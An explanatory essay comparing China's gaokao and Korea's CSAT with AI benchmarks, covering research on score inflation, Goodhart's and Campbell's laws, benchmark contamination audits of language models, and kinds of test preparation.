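# What national high-stakes examinations teach about optimizing learners toward a fixed test

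## National examinations and AI benchmarks: what each is and how each is used

A high-stakes examination is a test whose result decides something important for the person taking it or for their school. In China and South Korea, one national examination at the end of secondary school largely determines which university a student can enter, and students spend years preparing for it. Education researchers have long studied how this preparation affects learning. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now face a partly similar pressure. They compare their models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and a good result brings attention and customers. To the extent that the two kinds of test are alike, the research on examinations may help predict what happens when developers train models with a benchmark in mind.

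### The gaokao

The gaokao is China's national college entrance examination. About 12.9 million students were due to sit it in June 2026, down from 13.35 million a year earlier, according to Guangming Online's *12.9 mln Chinese students to participate in annual college entrance exam* (2026). The first day covers Chinese and mathematics, according to Global Times' *2026 gaokao kicks off with high-tech support, expanded academic options for candidates* (2026). A foreign language, usually English, is the third compulsory subject. Most candidates choose three more subjects from a list of sciences and humanities. The maximum total score is 750 in most provinces.

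Admission depends almost entirely on that total. Each university offers a set number of places to each province, and candidates compete for them against others from the same province. Candidates list the universities and courses they want, and the places go to the highest scorers who asked for them. Where a score of 600 can get a candidate in therefore depends on how many others in the province scored higher and how many places the universities have set aside there. Some families move to another province because the odds are better.

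The rewards for a high rank are large. Four years of higher education raise income by about 40%, and a degree from a top-tier university adds another 40%, according to *The Highest Exam*, a summary by the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions of a 2025 book by the economists Ruixue Jia and Hongbin Li with the writer Claire Cousineau. Only about 5% of candidates get into one of the top 100 universities. Chinese households spend an average of 17% of their income on education, which the book puts at five times the global figure.

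Families accept that so much depends on one number partly because of what it leaves out. Neither recommendations nor the ability to pay counts, as Andrew Batson points out in China Focus' *Exams are everything in China*, a review of the same book. Selection by examination also has a long history in China. For more than a thousand years the country chose officials through the imperial examination, the keju, which in theory any man could enter. The Communist government set up the gaokao in 1952 as a modern successor. It suspended the examination during the Cultural Revolution, when universities came to admit students on political recommendation, and restored it in 1977. Many Chinese families compare the gaokao with admission by political recommendation or by connections.

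The examination is fair on the day students take it, but their opportunities to prepare are much less equal. SCCEI reports that urban children receive four times as much tutoring as rural children, and that 51% of urban students go to college, compared with 35% of rural students. About a tenth of places at elite universities go to people repeating the examination, whose families must be able to afford another year of preparation.

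### The CSAT and India's entrance tests

South Korea's College Scholastic Ability Test (CSAT, or Suneung) is held on one Thursday each November. It covers Korean, mathematics, English, Korean history and elective subjects, and it matters most in the "regular" round of university admissions; other rounds give more weight to school records. In 2026 the test drew 551,864 applicants and ran from 8:40 a.m. to 5:45 p.m., according to The Korea Herald's *Over half million students take Suneung amid AI cheating concerns* (2026). The government halted takeoffs and landings across the country for 35 minutes so that candidates could hear the English listening questions. Ko Sang-min reported in the newspaper Segye Ilbo that about 196,000 applicants were repeat takers, the most in 23 years (*올해 수능에 N수생 20만명 몰렸다… 23년 만에 최대치*, 2026).

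India uses one national test, the Joint Entrance Examination, to rank applicants to its leading engineering institutes and another, the National Eligibility cum Entrance Test, to rank applicants to medical colleges.

### What a benchmark is and how a model gets its score

An AI benchmark plays a role loosely like that of an examination paper. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some "phenomenon" of interest. Its example is GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems. The task is to answer the problems, the metric is the share of final answers that exactly match the correct ones, and the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, which nobody can observe directly.

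Scoring is mostly automatic. A program sends each question to the model, extracts the final answer from the model's output, and compares it with a stored key. The score is the percentage of answers that match. For programming tasks, the program usually runs the model's code against a set of tests instead. Human raters or a second AI model may mark open-ended answers. Scores also depend on the test conditions. For example, a model with a calculator may do better on GSM8K than the same model without one.

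Artificial Analysis, an independent testing organization, runs every widely available model through a common set of tests and publishes the results alongside each model's price and speed, according to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026). Developers also publish scores in the reports they release with new models. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) uses the headline tables in five such reports, from Anthropic, OpenAI and three Chinese companies, to work out which benchmarks developers treat as serious evidence of capability. It keeps those cited in at least two of the reports.

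Developers also use these tables as advertising and have some control over them. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) gives two examples. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, told an interviewer that the team behind the company's Llama 4 models had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. OpenAI had paid for the creation of FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark, and both sides kept the arrangement quiet until OpenAI advertised its o3 model's score on it. A gaokao candidate cannot legally choose which papers to report or send a different person to each one.

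*More than Marketing?* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 19 people in research, policy and industry who had used benchmarks or decided against using them. A low score could stop an organization from deploying a model, but a high one did not guarantee deployment. People working on products often built their own tests because the public ones did not resemble the intended use. The sample was small and all the interviews took place in the United States in one month of 2024, so the finding is suggestive at best. If it holds more widely, buyers use benchmark scores as a first filter, whereas a gaokao score almost entirely determines university admission.

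*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes how scores reach investors, regulators and the media, besides buyers. In their account, investors put money into high-scoring developers, which makes a high score more valuable. The European Union's AI Act adds a legal use by requiring developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them under standardized protocols. Dave and colleagues built their account as the basis for a computer simulation. It is a plausible description of the pressures on developers, but they did not measure how strong each one is.

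### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues, a team led from the University of Oxford, have done the broadest study of how researchers build AI benchmarks. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 and narrowed them by keyword and with the help of an AI model. Then 29 experts chose and annotated the final 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark for language models (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) or substantially changed an old one.

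About 78% of the benchmarks defined what they were meant to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness." Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Just over half came with any evidence that they measured what they were supposed to.

Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. If a model answers 80% of 200 questions correctly, and the questions are a random sample of possible questions, the standard error of its score is the square root of 0.8 × 0.2 / 200, or about 2.8 percentage points. A two-point lead over another model could easily be due to chance, but a ranking would still place the model higher.

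The review also found that benchmark designers often borrow from human examinations, but it gives inconsistent figures for the share. Its results section reports that 42.6% of benchmarks reuse data from existing benchmarks and 38.2% use human examinations or other pre-existing sources. Its recommendations section puts earlier benchmarks and human examinations together at 38.2%. Both cannot be right, because if 42.6% reuse existing benchmarks, the combined share cannot be smaller than that. The safe reading is that at least 38% of benchmarks reuse material from these sources.

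An examination that works well for people can miss important abilities when it is reused as an AI benchmark. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's AIME score would not predict how well the model handles larger numbers.

The review covers academic conferences, so it misses benchmarks that companies release without peer review. Two reviewers annotating the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect), so the broad pattern is more trustworthy than any single percentage.

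### Domain, tested sample, stakes and washback

Four terms from the study of examinations apply to both settings. The domain is all the knowledge and skill that a test is meant to represent. The tested sample is the small part of the domain that the questions cover. The stakes are whatever depends on the result. Washback is the test's effect on what people teach and learn before it.

In gaokao mathematics, the domain is the mathematics of the senior secondary curriculum, which takes years to teach, and the tested sample is a single two-hour paper. The stakes are a university place and much of what follows from it. Washback includes the lessons that schools build around the examination and the private tutoring that, according to SCCEI, many families begin when a child is four or five. Washback can also affect which subjects students study. In South Korea, Ko reported that applicants were crowding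 into particular CSAT electives, probably more than at any time since a new version of the test began with the 2022 admissions year.

GSM8K has the same structure. Its domain is multi-step mathematical reasoning, or at least the grade-school part of it, and its tested sample is a particular set of word problems. When developers competed on it, the stakes were a better place in the published comparisons. Washback here means changes developers make to training data and methods because the benchmark exists. Bean and colleagues expect washback from any popular benchmark, because researchers working to improve on it come to favor techniques that suit its particular tasks.

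Washback can be good. For example, an examination with a listening section gives schools a reason to teach listening. In AI, a US defense research agency paid in the 1980s for a standard evaluation of speech-to-text systems. Hardy and colleagues recount that researchers could then measure their progress far more often, and that the field moved faster.

### Campbell's law and Goodhart's law

Long before AI benchmarks, people worried that a test would stop working once enough depended on it. Two "laws" from the 1970s express this worry, and people often treat them as the same.

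The American psychologist Donald Campbell presented a version of his law at a conference in Hungary in 1974 and published it in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). He wrote, "The more any quantitative social indicator is used for social decision-making ..." Campbell spoke of "laws" in the plural, and the sentence contains two claims, that the indicator becomes less accurate and that the activity it measures gets worse. He applied both to schools. In his view, achievement tests may be good indicators as long as teachers aim at general competence. Once scores become the goal of teaching, the tests lose that value and the teaching suffers.

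Goodhart's law comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks looked for a measure of the money supply that moved in step with national income, then tried to control inflation by controlling that measure. The old relationship soon broke down. The British economist Charles Goodhart said at a 1975 conference in Sydney that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ..." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes this version and notes that Campbell arguably made the point first. The more familiar wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing about British universities in 1997. FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, an entry in a glossary for researchers, records that Strathern was referring to examination performance.

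Goodhart's version concerns only the link between a measure and the thing it tracks, not whether that thing gets better or worse. A school's scores could become a poor guide to its students' mathematical skill even while that skill improved. Campbell's second claim is stronger because it predicts damage to the thing being measured.

Campbell's law and Goodhart's law are not laws in the scientific sense. Campbell described the supporting evidence as mostly anecdotal. Goodhart later called his remark a throwaway line based on limited observation, in an account that the blog post *Goodhart's law* (2018) reproduces. Neither estimated how large the effect is or how quickly it appears, but examinations are one of the few places where researchers have been able to measure both. The central question is what happens to the ability a fixed test stands for when teachers or developers optimize a learner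 toward that test. The ability might rise along with the score, rise by less, stay the same, or fall.

### Three meanings of "fixed"

The effect of optimizing learners toward a fixed test probably depends on what stays fixed. If the questions are fixed, a learner can score higher by memorizing answers. If the format is fixed, meaning the types of question and the way examiners mark them, practice on those types helps even when every question is new. If the syllabus is fixed, a learner can score higher by studying only the listed topics.

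The gaokao has a fairly stable format and a published syllabus, but its questions are new each year. Students therefore gain little from memorizing last year's answers, though they may gain a lot from practicing the same types of question. Many public benchmarks keep the same questions as well as the same format and subject matter. Developers test one model after another on them, and often many versions of the same model. This can distort scores even when nobody cheats. If a team tries 50 variants of a training method and keeps the one that does best on the benchmark, some of that variant's lead will come from chance or from a good fit with those particular questions.

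A benchmark's questions usually stay the same until developers move on to another test. Several leading models now score above 90% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, which leaves little room to tell them apart. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) documents that recent release reports often drop MMLU in favor of harder tests.

Students who sit AIME see its problems for the first time on the day of the exam, but once the problems and solutions are online, they can end up in the training data of any later model. A benchmark with fixed questions is therefore more like a school system that gives the same test form several years in a row than like the gaokao.

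## Score inflation: when scores rise faster than the skill

Score inflation is the part of a score gain that is not matched by a gain in mastery of the domain. If a student's score rises by ΔS percentage points while the share of the domain they have mastered rises by ΔD points, the inflation is ΔS − ΔD. Researchers cannot observe ΔD directly because the domain is too large to test in full, so they estimate it with an audit test, a second test, covering the same domain, that nobody has prepared for.

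### A worked example

Suppose a domain has 100 topics and the test covers the same 20 every year. A student knows 10 of the tested topics and 40 of the 80 untested ones. After a year spent mostly on the tested topics, the student has learned eight more of them and forgotten two of the untested ones.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tested topics known (of 20) | 10 | 18 |
| Untested topics known (of 80) | 40 | 38 |
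| Test score | 50% | 90% |
| Share of the domain known | 50% | 56% |
| Expected score on an audit drawn from all 100 topics | 50% | 56% |

The score rises by 40 points and mastery of the domain by 6, so 34 of the 40 points are inflation. Nobody cheated, and the student did learn eight topics, but it would be wrong to conclude from the score that the student now knows 90% of the domain.

An audit test on 20 topics drawn at random from all 100 would reveal this, because the student's expected score would rise only from 50% to 56%. If the audit covered only the 80 untested topics, the expected score would fall from 50% to 47.5%, even though the student knows more overall than before. A 20-topic audit is also an imprecise measure of one student, because its standard error is about 10 points, which is larger than the gain in mastery. Researchers therefore average over many students.

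A good audit needs more than new questions. If examiners wrote 20 new questions on the same 20 topics, the student would score 90% again. Such a test would detect memorization of last year's answers, but it would miss all of the inflation in this example.

### A district that changed its test

During the 1980s, many American states and school districts began to judge schools by their test scores, and in many places the scores rose. *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (Koretz, Linn and colleagues, 1991) examined whether such results could be trusted in one large, poor urban district, which the researchers agreed not to name. Until 1986 the district gave its third graders a commercial multiple-choice test that the researchers call Test C. It then switched to a similar one, Test B. The district published every school's results.

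The district reported scores as grade equivalents, in which 3.7 is the national median for a third grader in spring and 0.1 is one month of schooling. The median school scored 4.25 in mathematics on Test C in 1986 and 3.7 on Test B the next year, a fall of about half a school year. By 1990 the median was back up to 4.3. A parent following the published results would have seen three years of steady recovery.

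In 1990 the researchers gave 840 students in 36 schools Test C, which their teachers no longer prepared them for. The median school scored 3.83, about four months lower than in 1986 on the same test. Students had apparently become better at Test B without becoming better at mathematics in general.

Score inflation did not cause all of the original drop. The publisher of Test B had set its national norms seven years later than those for Test C, when students across the country were scoring higher. The researchers corrected for this by converting their Test C results to newer norms, which widened the 1990 gap. With this correction, the median school scored six months lower on Test C than on Test B. About 750 students took both tests that year. In mathematics, the median student was at the 67th percentile nationally on Test B and the 51st on Test C.

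The team also wrote a test that covered the same content as Test B but used other formats, including open-ended questions. Such questions might be harder for any student, so the team first calibrated the new test against Test B in two other districts. Students in the audited district still scored lower on the new test than on Test B, by 15 percentile points in mathematics and 7 in reading.

The reading results were otherwise mixed. Scores on the old reading test had also fallen by four months since 1986, but students who took both tests in 1990 earned about the same grade equivalent on each. Published reading scores had barely risen since the switch to Test B, so there was little gain to inflate.

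### Texas and Chicago

Few districts keep an old test that researchers can give again, so later studies mostly compared scores on a high-stakes test with scores on another test that students were already taking.

In Texas, scores on the state's own test, the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS), rose sharply during the 1990s. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared those gains with the state's results on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that has no consequences for students or schools. Texas fourth graders improved more in NAEP mathematics than students nationally, but by less than their TAAS scores implied. According to Education Next's *RAND versus RAND*, the state's other NAEP gains were small and close to the national trend.

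The score gap between white and minority students also differed between the two tests. It was shrinking quickly on the TAAS, but on NAEP it was larger and growing slightly. Daniel Koretz, the lead researcher of the 1991 study, described this difference in an interview for *Can we trust the results of high-stakes tests?* (Barker, 2019). He added that a number of American studies had found gains on high-stakes tests three to six times as large as they should be. If so, between two-thirds and five-sixths of those gains were inflation. Koretz is a leading critic of high-stakes testing, and his summary is not a systematic review.

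The Texas study came out two weeks before the 2000 presidential election, in which the state's governor was a candidate. It seemed to contradict another report from the same research organization, RAND. The other team, led by David Grissmer, had found that Texas students scored higher on NAEP than students in other states after adjusting for family background. The RAND edition of *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* points out that the two teams had asked different questions. Texas students could have been ahead of similar students elsewhere while the state's own test exaggerated how quickly they were improving.

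Chicago is a harder case to interpret. From 1996, the city required students in grades 3, 6 and 8 to reach a minimum score on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills (ITBS) before moving up. In the fall of 1997 it held back about 20% of third graders. Schools with very low reading scores went on probation, and their staff could lose their jobs.

In *High Stakes in Chicago*, published in Education Next, Brian Jacob used results from before the city's high-stakes testing policy to predict how later students would have scored without it, allowing for changes in who the students were. By 2000, actual ITBS scores were about 0.3 standard deviations above the prediction in mathematics and 0.2 in reading. Scores in comparable Midwestern cities stayed roughly flat.

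Chicago students also took a state test, the IGAP, which carried no sanctions. Their IGAP scores improved about as much over the decade as their ITBS scores, but the IGAP improvement had mostly started before 1996 and did not speed up when the new policy arrived. On that comparison, the policy raised ITBS scores but did little for IGAP scores, so the similar gains over the decade are not good evidence that the ITBS gains were real.

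Jacob declined to choose between these readings because the tests measured somewhat different skills, with more weight on computation in the ITBS and on problem-solving in the IGAP. Results on individual ITBS questions fit this explanation. Students improved by 7.1 percentage points on number concepts and 6.8 on computation, but by only 4.3 on problem-solving. Gains in reading were similar across question types.

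Jacob also objected to treating inflated gains as worthless. A child who has learned to add fractions has learned something useful, even if the score overstates how much mathematics the child knows. So has a student who has learned the eight topics in the worked example. Whether the gain is worth having depends partly on what the student would have learned otherwise, and Chicago's IGAP scores at least did not fall.

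### Are the audits themselves reliable?

The testing researcher Richard Phelps rejects much of this work. In *The “Teaching to the Test” Family of Fallacies* (2017), he argues that lax security, not high stakes, causes score inflation. He starts from a 1980s scandal, when the physician John Cannell discovered that every American state using nationally normed tests reported scores above the national average. Those tests carried no formal stakes, but states bought them off the shelf and often reused the same forms, so teachers came to know the questions. Phelps sees no inflation on university admission tests such as the SAT, which have high stakes but tight security.

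Phelps is probably right that reusing questions can inflate scores even when the stakes are low. But scores on secure tests can also be inflated, as in the worked example, where the student's score is inflated by 34 points without the student seeing any question in advance. The fall in average SAT scores before the 1990s, which Phelps offers as evidence, does not rule out inflation, because skill could have fallen further than scores.

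Koretz and colleagues gave about 135 students a parallel form of Test B, with the same content and format but different questions, a few weeks after the district gave the original. If teachers had drilled students on the actual questions or corrected their answer sheets, scores should have dropped on the parallel form. They stayed within one month of schooling, or two percentile points, of the original scores. Most of the inflation therefore seems to have come from preparation for Test B's content and format rather than from knowledge of its questions.

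Phelps also argues that audits make real gains look false because students do not try hard on tests that do not count. But the parallel form did not count either, and students did about as well on it as on the test that did. This evidence is limited because the sample was small, and practice from the first sitting might have raised scores on the second and hidden a loss of effort. Still, a general lack of effort would also have lowered reading scores on Test C, and those hardly differed from Test B reading scores in grade equivalents.

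Low effort on NAEP is only a limited problem for the Texas comparison, because Klein and colleagues compared gains over time. If students try equally little every year, their scores will be too low but the trend will be right. Effort is a more serious concern in Chicago, where Jacob notes that students probably tried harder on the ITBS once it counted and may have tried less on the IGAP. That would make the two trends diverge even if students were learning the material on both tests equally well.

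A third complaint, and a fair one, is that nobody can check a study that names neither its district nor its tests. The researchers say they had to promise confidentiality because of the political risk, and that another district withdrew weeks before testing despite that promise. Outsiders can check the Texas and Chicago results, but those comparisons are less clean because the tests differed more in content.

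Phelps also denies that the district's test was "high-stakes" in the usual sense, since the researchers say only that people perceived it that way. If Phelps is right, the study provides weaker evidence about the effects of formal sanctions, but it still found score inflation. Publishing school results may have been enough pressure to cause it.

### What this means for the gaokao

These studies all cover American school tests, mostly taken by elementary school children, and the consequences fell largely on teachers and schools. They give no estimate of inflation for the gaokao. Gaokao candidates have much more at stake personally and prepare for much longer, which could make inflation worse. But the gaokao's questions are new each year and its security is tight, so on Phelps's account there should be little or no inflation.

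Guessing the questions in advance probably does little to inflate gaokao scores. A student in Tianjin told Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) that examiners write questions to defeat such guessing, and the education ministry warned families that year about advertisements claiming that AI could predict the questions. Practice on familiar question types could still inflate scores, as it appears to have done in the American district.

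The gaokao would be difficult to audit in the same way. Average scores are hard to compare between years, because a higher average may only mean that the paper was easier. Researchers could ask candidates to take a second test of the same curriculum in an unfamiliar format, but few students would try hard on another test right after the gaokao, which would make Phelps's objection about effort much harder to answer.

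### New questions for AI models

Auditing an AI model is easier in some ways, because a model does not get tired or lose interest when a test stops counting, and researchers can give it several tests in one afternoon. The main worry is contamination, meaning that the benchmark's questions or close variants were in the training data.

The classic audit of score inflation in language models is *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, had been public for years. Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote a new set, GSM1k, that matched it in style and difficulty, then gave both sets to the same models. Several families of models did worse on the new problems, which suggested that their GSM8K scores were inflated. The strongest models of the time showed little sign of this. Those models are long out of date,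 but the design is still useful because it compares a familiar test with an unfamiliar one of similar difficulty.

National examinations regularly supply new questions. The writers of the CSAT work in isolation for about 40 days before the test, and the paper becomes public only after students have taken it. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the 2026 Korean CSAT Mathematics Exam* (Pyeon, Heo and colleagues, 2025) used this to rule out contamination. The "2026" exam took place in November 2025, for admission the following year. The team digitized all 46 mathematics questions within two hours of their release and began testing 24 models, all of which had come out before the exam.

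When the questions were given in Korean as text only, OpenAI's GPT-5 Codex answered all of them correctly. Grok 4 scored 97.8, and gpt-oss-20B, a much smaller model, scored 95.7. Llama 4 Maverick came last with 21.7. The paper describes these scores as weighted by each question's point value, but they match the unweighted percentage of the 46 questions answered correctly. On average, the models did worse on the questions the examiners considered harder, earning over 90% of the available points on the two- and three-point questions but only 71% on the four-point ones.

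Time limits greatly lowered some models' scores. Students have 100 minutes to answer 30 questions, so the researchers allowed the models 152 minutes for 46. Kimi K2 Thinking took 565 minutes, and it scored 82.6 without the time limit and 12.5 with it.

These results show that the best models of late 2025 could solve new CSAT problems without having seen the answers. They cannot be used to work out how much the models' scores on other tests were inflated, because the team did not also test the models on an older CSAT paper that might have been in their training data. In the American study's terms, a new CSAT paper is a parallel form, because the questions change but the syllabus and format stay much the same. The students in the American district also did well on their parallel form, even though their scores were inflated.

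A Sogang University team led by Kim Jongrak went a little further by changing the type of question. The Asia Business Daily's *Korean AI Models Asked to Solve CSAT Math Problems* reports that the team gave ten models 20 of the hardest CSAT mathematics questions and 30 essay questions from Korean, Indian and Japanese entrance examinations. The five foreign models scored between 76 and 92. Of the five Korean models, Solar Pro-2 scored 58, three scored in the 20s and one small model scored 2, even though the team let the Korean models use Python.

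The team then tested the models on ten questions from its own collection, which ranges from undergraduate to research level. The foreign models scored between 82.8 and 90, and the Korean ones between 7.1 and 53.3. The foreign models' lead would be hard to explain by preparation for entrance examinations alone, since they kept it on questions of a different kind. But ten questions are too few to measure anything precisely.

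### Recent CSAT and gaokao results

By the November 2026 CSAT, the best models had reached the maximum score. Lee Na-yeon (2026) reported in *AI로 수능 풀었더니…GPT·제미나이 '만점', 한국 모델은*, for ZDNet Korea, that the latest OpenAI and Google models scored 450 out of 450, while the best Korean model was more than 35 points behind. In a less formal test, described in *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math*, Jung (2026) found that the paid model Claude Opus 5.5 answered all 74 English reading and mathematics questions correctly. The free version of ChatGPT got every English question right but only 32 of the 46 in mathematics. Settings and tool use differed, so this was not a fair ranking of the companies' models, but it does show that a result for one version of a product may not apply to the version most people use.

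Like MMLU, the CSAT is now too easy to separate the best models, but it can still be useful for other kinds of audit. Jang Yoon-woo (2026), in *지문없이 문제만 보여줬는데도…AI, 수능 문제 다 맞혀냈다*, describes how the Korean newspaper Herald Business gave an AI four reading questions from the previous year's CSAT, with the answer options but without the literary text. The AI got all four right. With five options per question, the chance of doing that by guessing is 1 in 625.

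The AI may have worked out the answers from how the options were written, as the newspaper suggests, or it may have already known the literary works or seen the year-old questions in training. In each case, it earned marks for reading comprehension without reading the text. Four questions are too few to show how common this is, but repeating the test on a whole paper on the day of its release would be easy and would rule out the possibility that the AI had seen the questions in training.

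Models' results on the gaokao have improved just as visibly. In 2024, Shanghai AI Lab gave seven models the Chinese, mathematics and English papers, and experienced markers graded the answers without knowing that AI had written them. One of Alibaba's Qwen models got the best total, 303 out of 420. No model passed mathematics, where the top score was 75 out of 150. Global Times' *AI models get poor score when tackling gaokao questions* (2024) reports that the markers found the models good at remembering formulas but poor at applying them flexibly.

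Two years later, a research institute at a Guangzhou newspaper tested eight models on a full set of gaokao subjects. Claude Opus 4.8 and iFlytek's Spark X2 tied for the top science-track score, 708 out of 750 (Yangcheng Evening News, *广东高考放榜，大模型“高考全科”测评*, 2026). In another 2026 test, Tencent's assistant Yuanbao scored 150 out of 150 in mathematics and 142 out of 150 in Chinese (Zhidongxi, *从高考数学满分到AI辅助填志愿，国产大模型走到哪一步了？*, 2026).

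The exact scores are somewhat uncertain. The Guangzhou institute pieced its papers together from versions circulating online and replaced the Guangdong geography paper with one from Shandong. Two teachers marked the open questions blind, but official markers might have been stricter or more lenient. When the web version of a model is tested some time after an exam, it may also find published answers if it can search the internet. Pyeon and colleagues reduced this risk by setting a two-hour deadline for digitizing the paper.

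Even so, a rise from failing mathematics to full marks in two years is far too large for marking to explain. Because each gaokao paper is new, memorizing old answers cannot explain much of it either. Models have become much better at solving gaokao problems, but we cannot tell from gaokao papers how much of that improvement extends to mathematics that looks unlike the gaokao.

### An audit without new questions

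Writing new questions takes time, and they are only new once. Song, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, propose a way to audit a benchmark using its existing questions. They define the problem as the difference between a model's benchmark score and the score it would get with contamination removed as far as possible:

Δ = s(benchmark) − s(contamination removed)

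This measures a gap at one moment, but score inflation as defined above concerns a gain over time. Nobody can observe the second term, so the researchers look for indirect signs that Δ is large.

They took 100 questions from a public multiple-choice benchmark and tested 12 models. Each model played two roles, a "router" that passes the question on and a "worker" that answers it without seeing the original. The audit had four steps:

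1. One router passed on the whole question as accurately as it could, without giving an answer. The worker's score on these versions was the clean baseline.
2. Between one and nine routers each received the question with instructions to delete useful information, reword the rest and add irrelevant material.
3. The worker received all the damaged versions together and chose an answer.
4. The researchers compared the worker's score with its clean baseline.

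Damaging a question should not make it easier. If a model does better on damaged versions, the researchers suspect that fragments of the question have triggered its memory of the benchmark or something similar.

Five of the 12 models beat their clean baseline with one router, and 10 did with eight. Qwen3-Next-80B beat its baseline in all nine settings and DeepSeek-Chat in only one. Adding routers also turned a net loss of correct answers into a net gain. Across all models, the damage with one router turned 112 wrong answers into right ones and 150 right answers into wrong ones. With nine routers, it turned 180 wrong answers right and 116 right answers wrong.

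Song and colleagues conclude that two models with similar scores may deserve different levels of trust, which may be true, but their experiment is weak evidence for it. With only 100 questions, small differences are mostly chance, yet they counted any increase over the baseline as an anomaly. For example, they counted Seed-1.6-Flash with five routers, which gained seven correct answers and lost six. Across all models and settings, 62 of the 108 comparisons were above the baseline, not far from the half that chance alone might produce. Each model's nine comparisons also used the same baseline run, so one unlucky run could make a model look suspicious in all nine.

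The baseline may be faulty. Qwen3.5-35B scored 16% on the supposedly clean questions, which is worse than guessing if there were four options. It scored 42% with nine routers, the largest increase in the study, but zero with six, seven and eight. Another Qwen model scored zero in five settings. A model that guessed would almost never get all 100 multiple-choice questions wrong, so the zeros probably reflect a technical failure, such as answers in the wrong format. Across all settings, damaged questions lowered scores by about half a point on average, but without the eight zero scores, they raised scores by about two points.

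The pattern with more routers could also have an innocent explanation. Each router may delete something different, so nine damaged versions together could contain almost the whole question. If the single router in the clean condition sometimes left out an important detail, the worker would get more information from the nine. Song and colleagues recognize that routers can fill in each other's gaps, but they assume the effect is small because the clean version is nearly complete, which is doubtful given the baseline of 16%.

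Running the same procedure on a new CSAT paper within hours of its release would help separate the two explanations. No model could have memorized those questions, so if damaged versions still raised scores, memorization could not be the reason.

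## Kinds of test preparation, from teaching the subject to memorising the answers

People use the phrase "teaching to the test" for many activities, from adding an hour of algebra each week to handing out stolen answers. All of these raise scores, but only some improve the skill being tested. A ten-point gain is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the students prepared. AI developers have their own versions of most of these activities.

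### Seven kinds of preparation

*Toward a Framework for Validating Gains Under High-Stakes Conditions* (Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton, 2001) classifies the ways schools prepare students for a high-stakes test into seven types. *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability* (Koretz, 2015) describes the same scheme but treats alignment as part of reallocation.

| Kind of preparation | Effect on the skill | Effect on the score | A borderline case |
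|---|---|---|---|
| More teaching time | Rises | Rises | A school adds an hour of mathematics by cutting an hour of art |
| Harder work | Rises | Rises | A class puts all its extra effort into past papers |
| Better teaching | Rises | Rises | A clear new way to teach slopes covers only the kind of graph that the test uses |
| Reallocation (moving time from untested to tested topics) | Rises on tested topics, may fall on others | Rises by more than the skill | A teacher drops an untested topic that few people need |
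| Alignment (matching lessons to the official standards behind the test) | Depends on what the standards leave out | Rises | Lessons cover every standard, but employers expect more |
| Coaching (practice on features of one particular test) | Little or no change | Usually rises | Students practice a very unusual answer format before they first meet it |
| Cheating | No change | Rises | A student practices on old questions without knowing that the test will reuse them |

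Supporters of high-stakes testing hope for more time, harder work and better teaching, and Koretz expects all three to produce real gains, up to a point. He accepts that reallocation can help students if the time goes to more important material. He also accepts that coaching can, in rare cases, make a score more accurate, when a format is so strange that students would otherwise do worse than they should.

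Reallocation and coaching inflate scores in different ways, which Koretz explains with two sets of weights. A test score combines many elements of performance. An element's test weight is its influence on the score, and its inference weight is its importance to whatever people want to conclude from the score. If the score and mastery of the domain are both weighted averages of these elements, then

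inflation = Σ (wᵢ − vᵢ) × Δpᵢ

where wᵢ is the test weight of element i, vᵢ is its inference weight, and Δpᵢ is the change in the student's performance on it. In the earlier example of 100 topics, each of the 20 tested topics has a test weight of 5% and an inference weight of 1%, so each of the eight newly learned topics adds four points of inflation. Each of the two forgotten topics adds one more, which makes 34.

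With reallocation, the result on each tested topic can be accurate, and the error comes from treating those topics as typical of the rest. Coaching can also make the result on a single topic misleading. Koretz cites a preparation book for the Massachusetts tests that advised students to memorize common Pythagorean triples, such as 3, 4 and 5, for questions about right triangles. A student who has memorized that triple can find the longest side when the short sides are 3 and 4, but may not be able to when they are 2 and 3.

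Koretz argued in Education Week (2008) that aligning lessons with official standards gives no protection against inflated scores if teachers neglect other material that people assume the score covers. Kentucky required its state tests to follow the framework of the federal NAEP, yet fourth-grade reading scores rose steeply on the state test and not at all on NAEP. Koretz also imagines an employer near Washington, D.C., who hires people schooled in Virginia, Maryland and the District. Each place once had its own mathematics standards, but the employer would expect every hire to know the same mathematics.

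### How predictable American state tests were

To coach students for a test, a teacher has to know something about the questions in advance, and past papers often provide enough information. Koretz describes an analysis he did with Holcombe and Jennings of the mathematics tests in New York and Massachusetts from 2006 to 2008. Over those three years, the eighth-grade test covered 90% of the state's standards in Massachusetts but only 58% in New York.

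Some standards also came up far more often than others. One New York algebra standard, on the angles formed when a line crosses parallel lines, appeared six times in the first four years of the testing program. Another, on representing numerical information in several ways, never appeared. Nothing in the curriculum document suggested that the standard on angles was more important.

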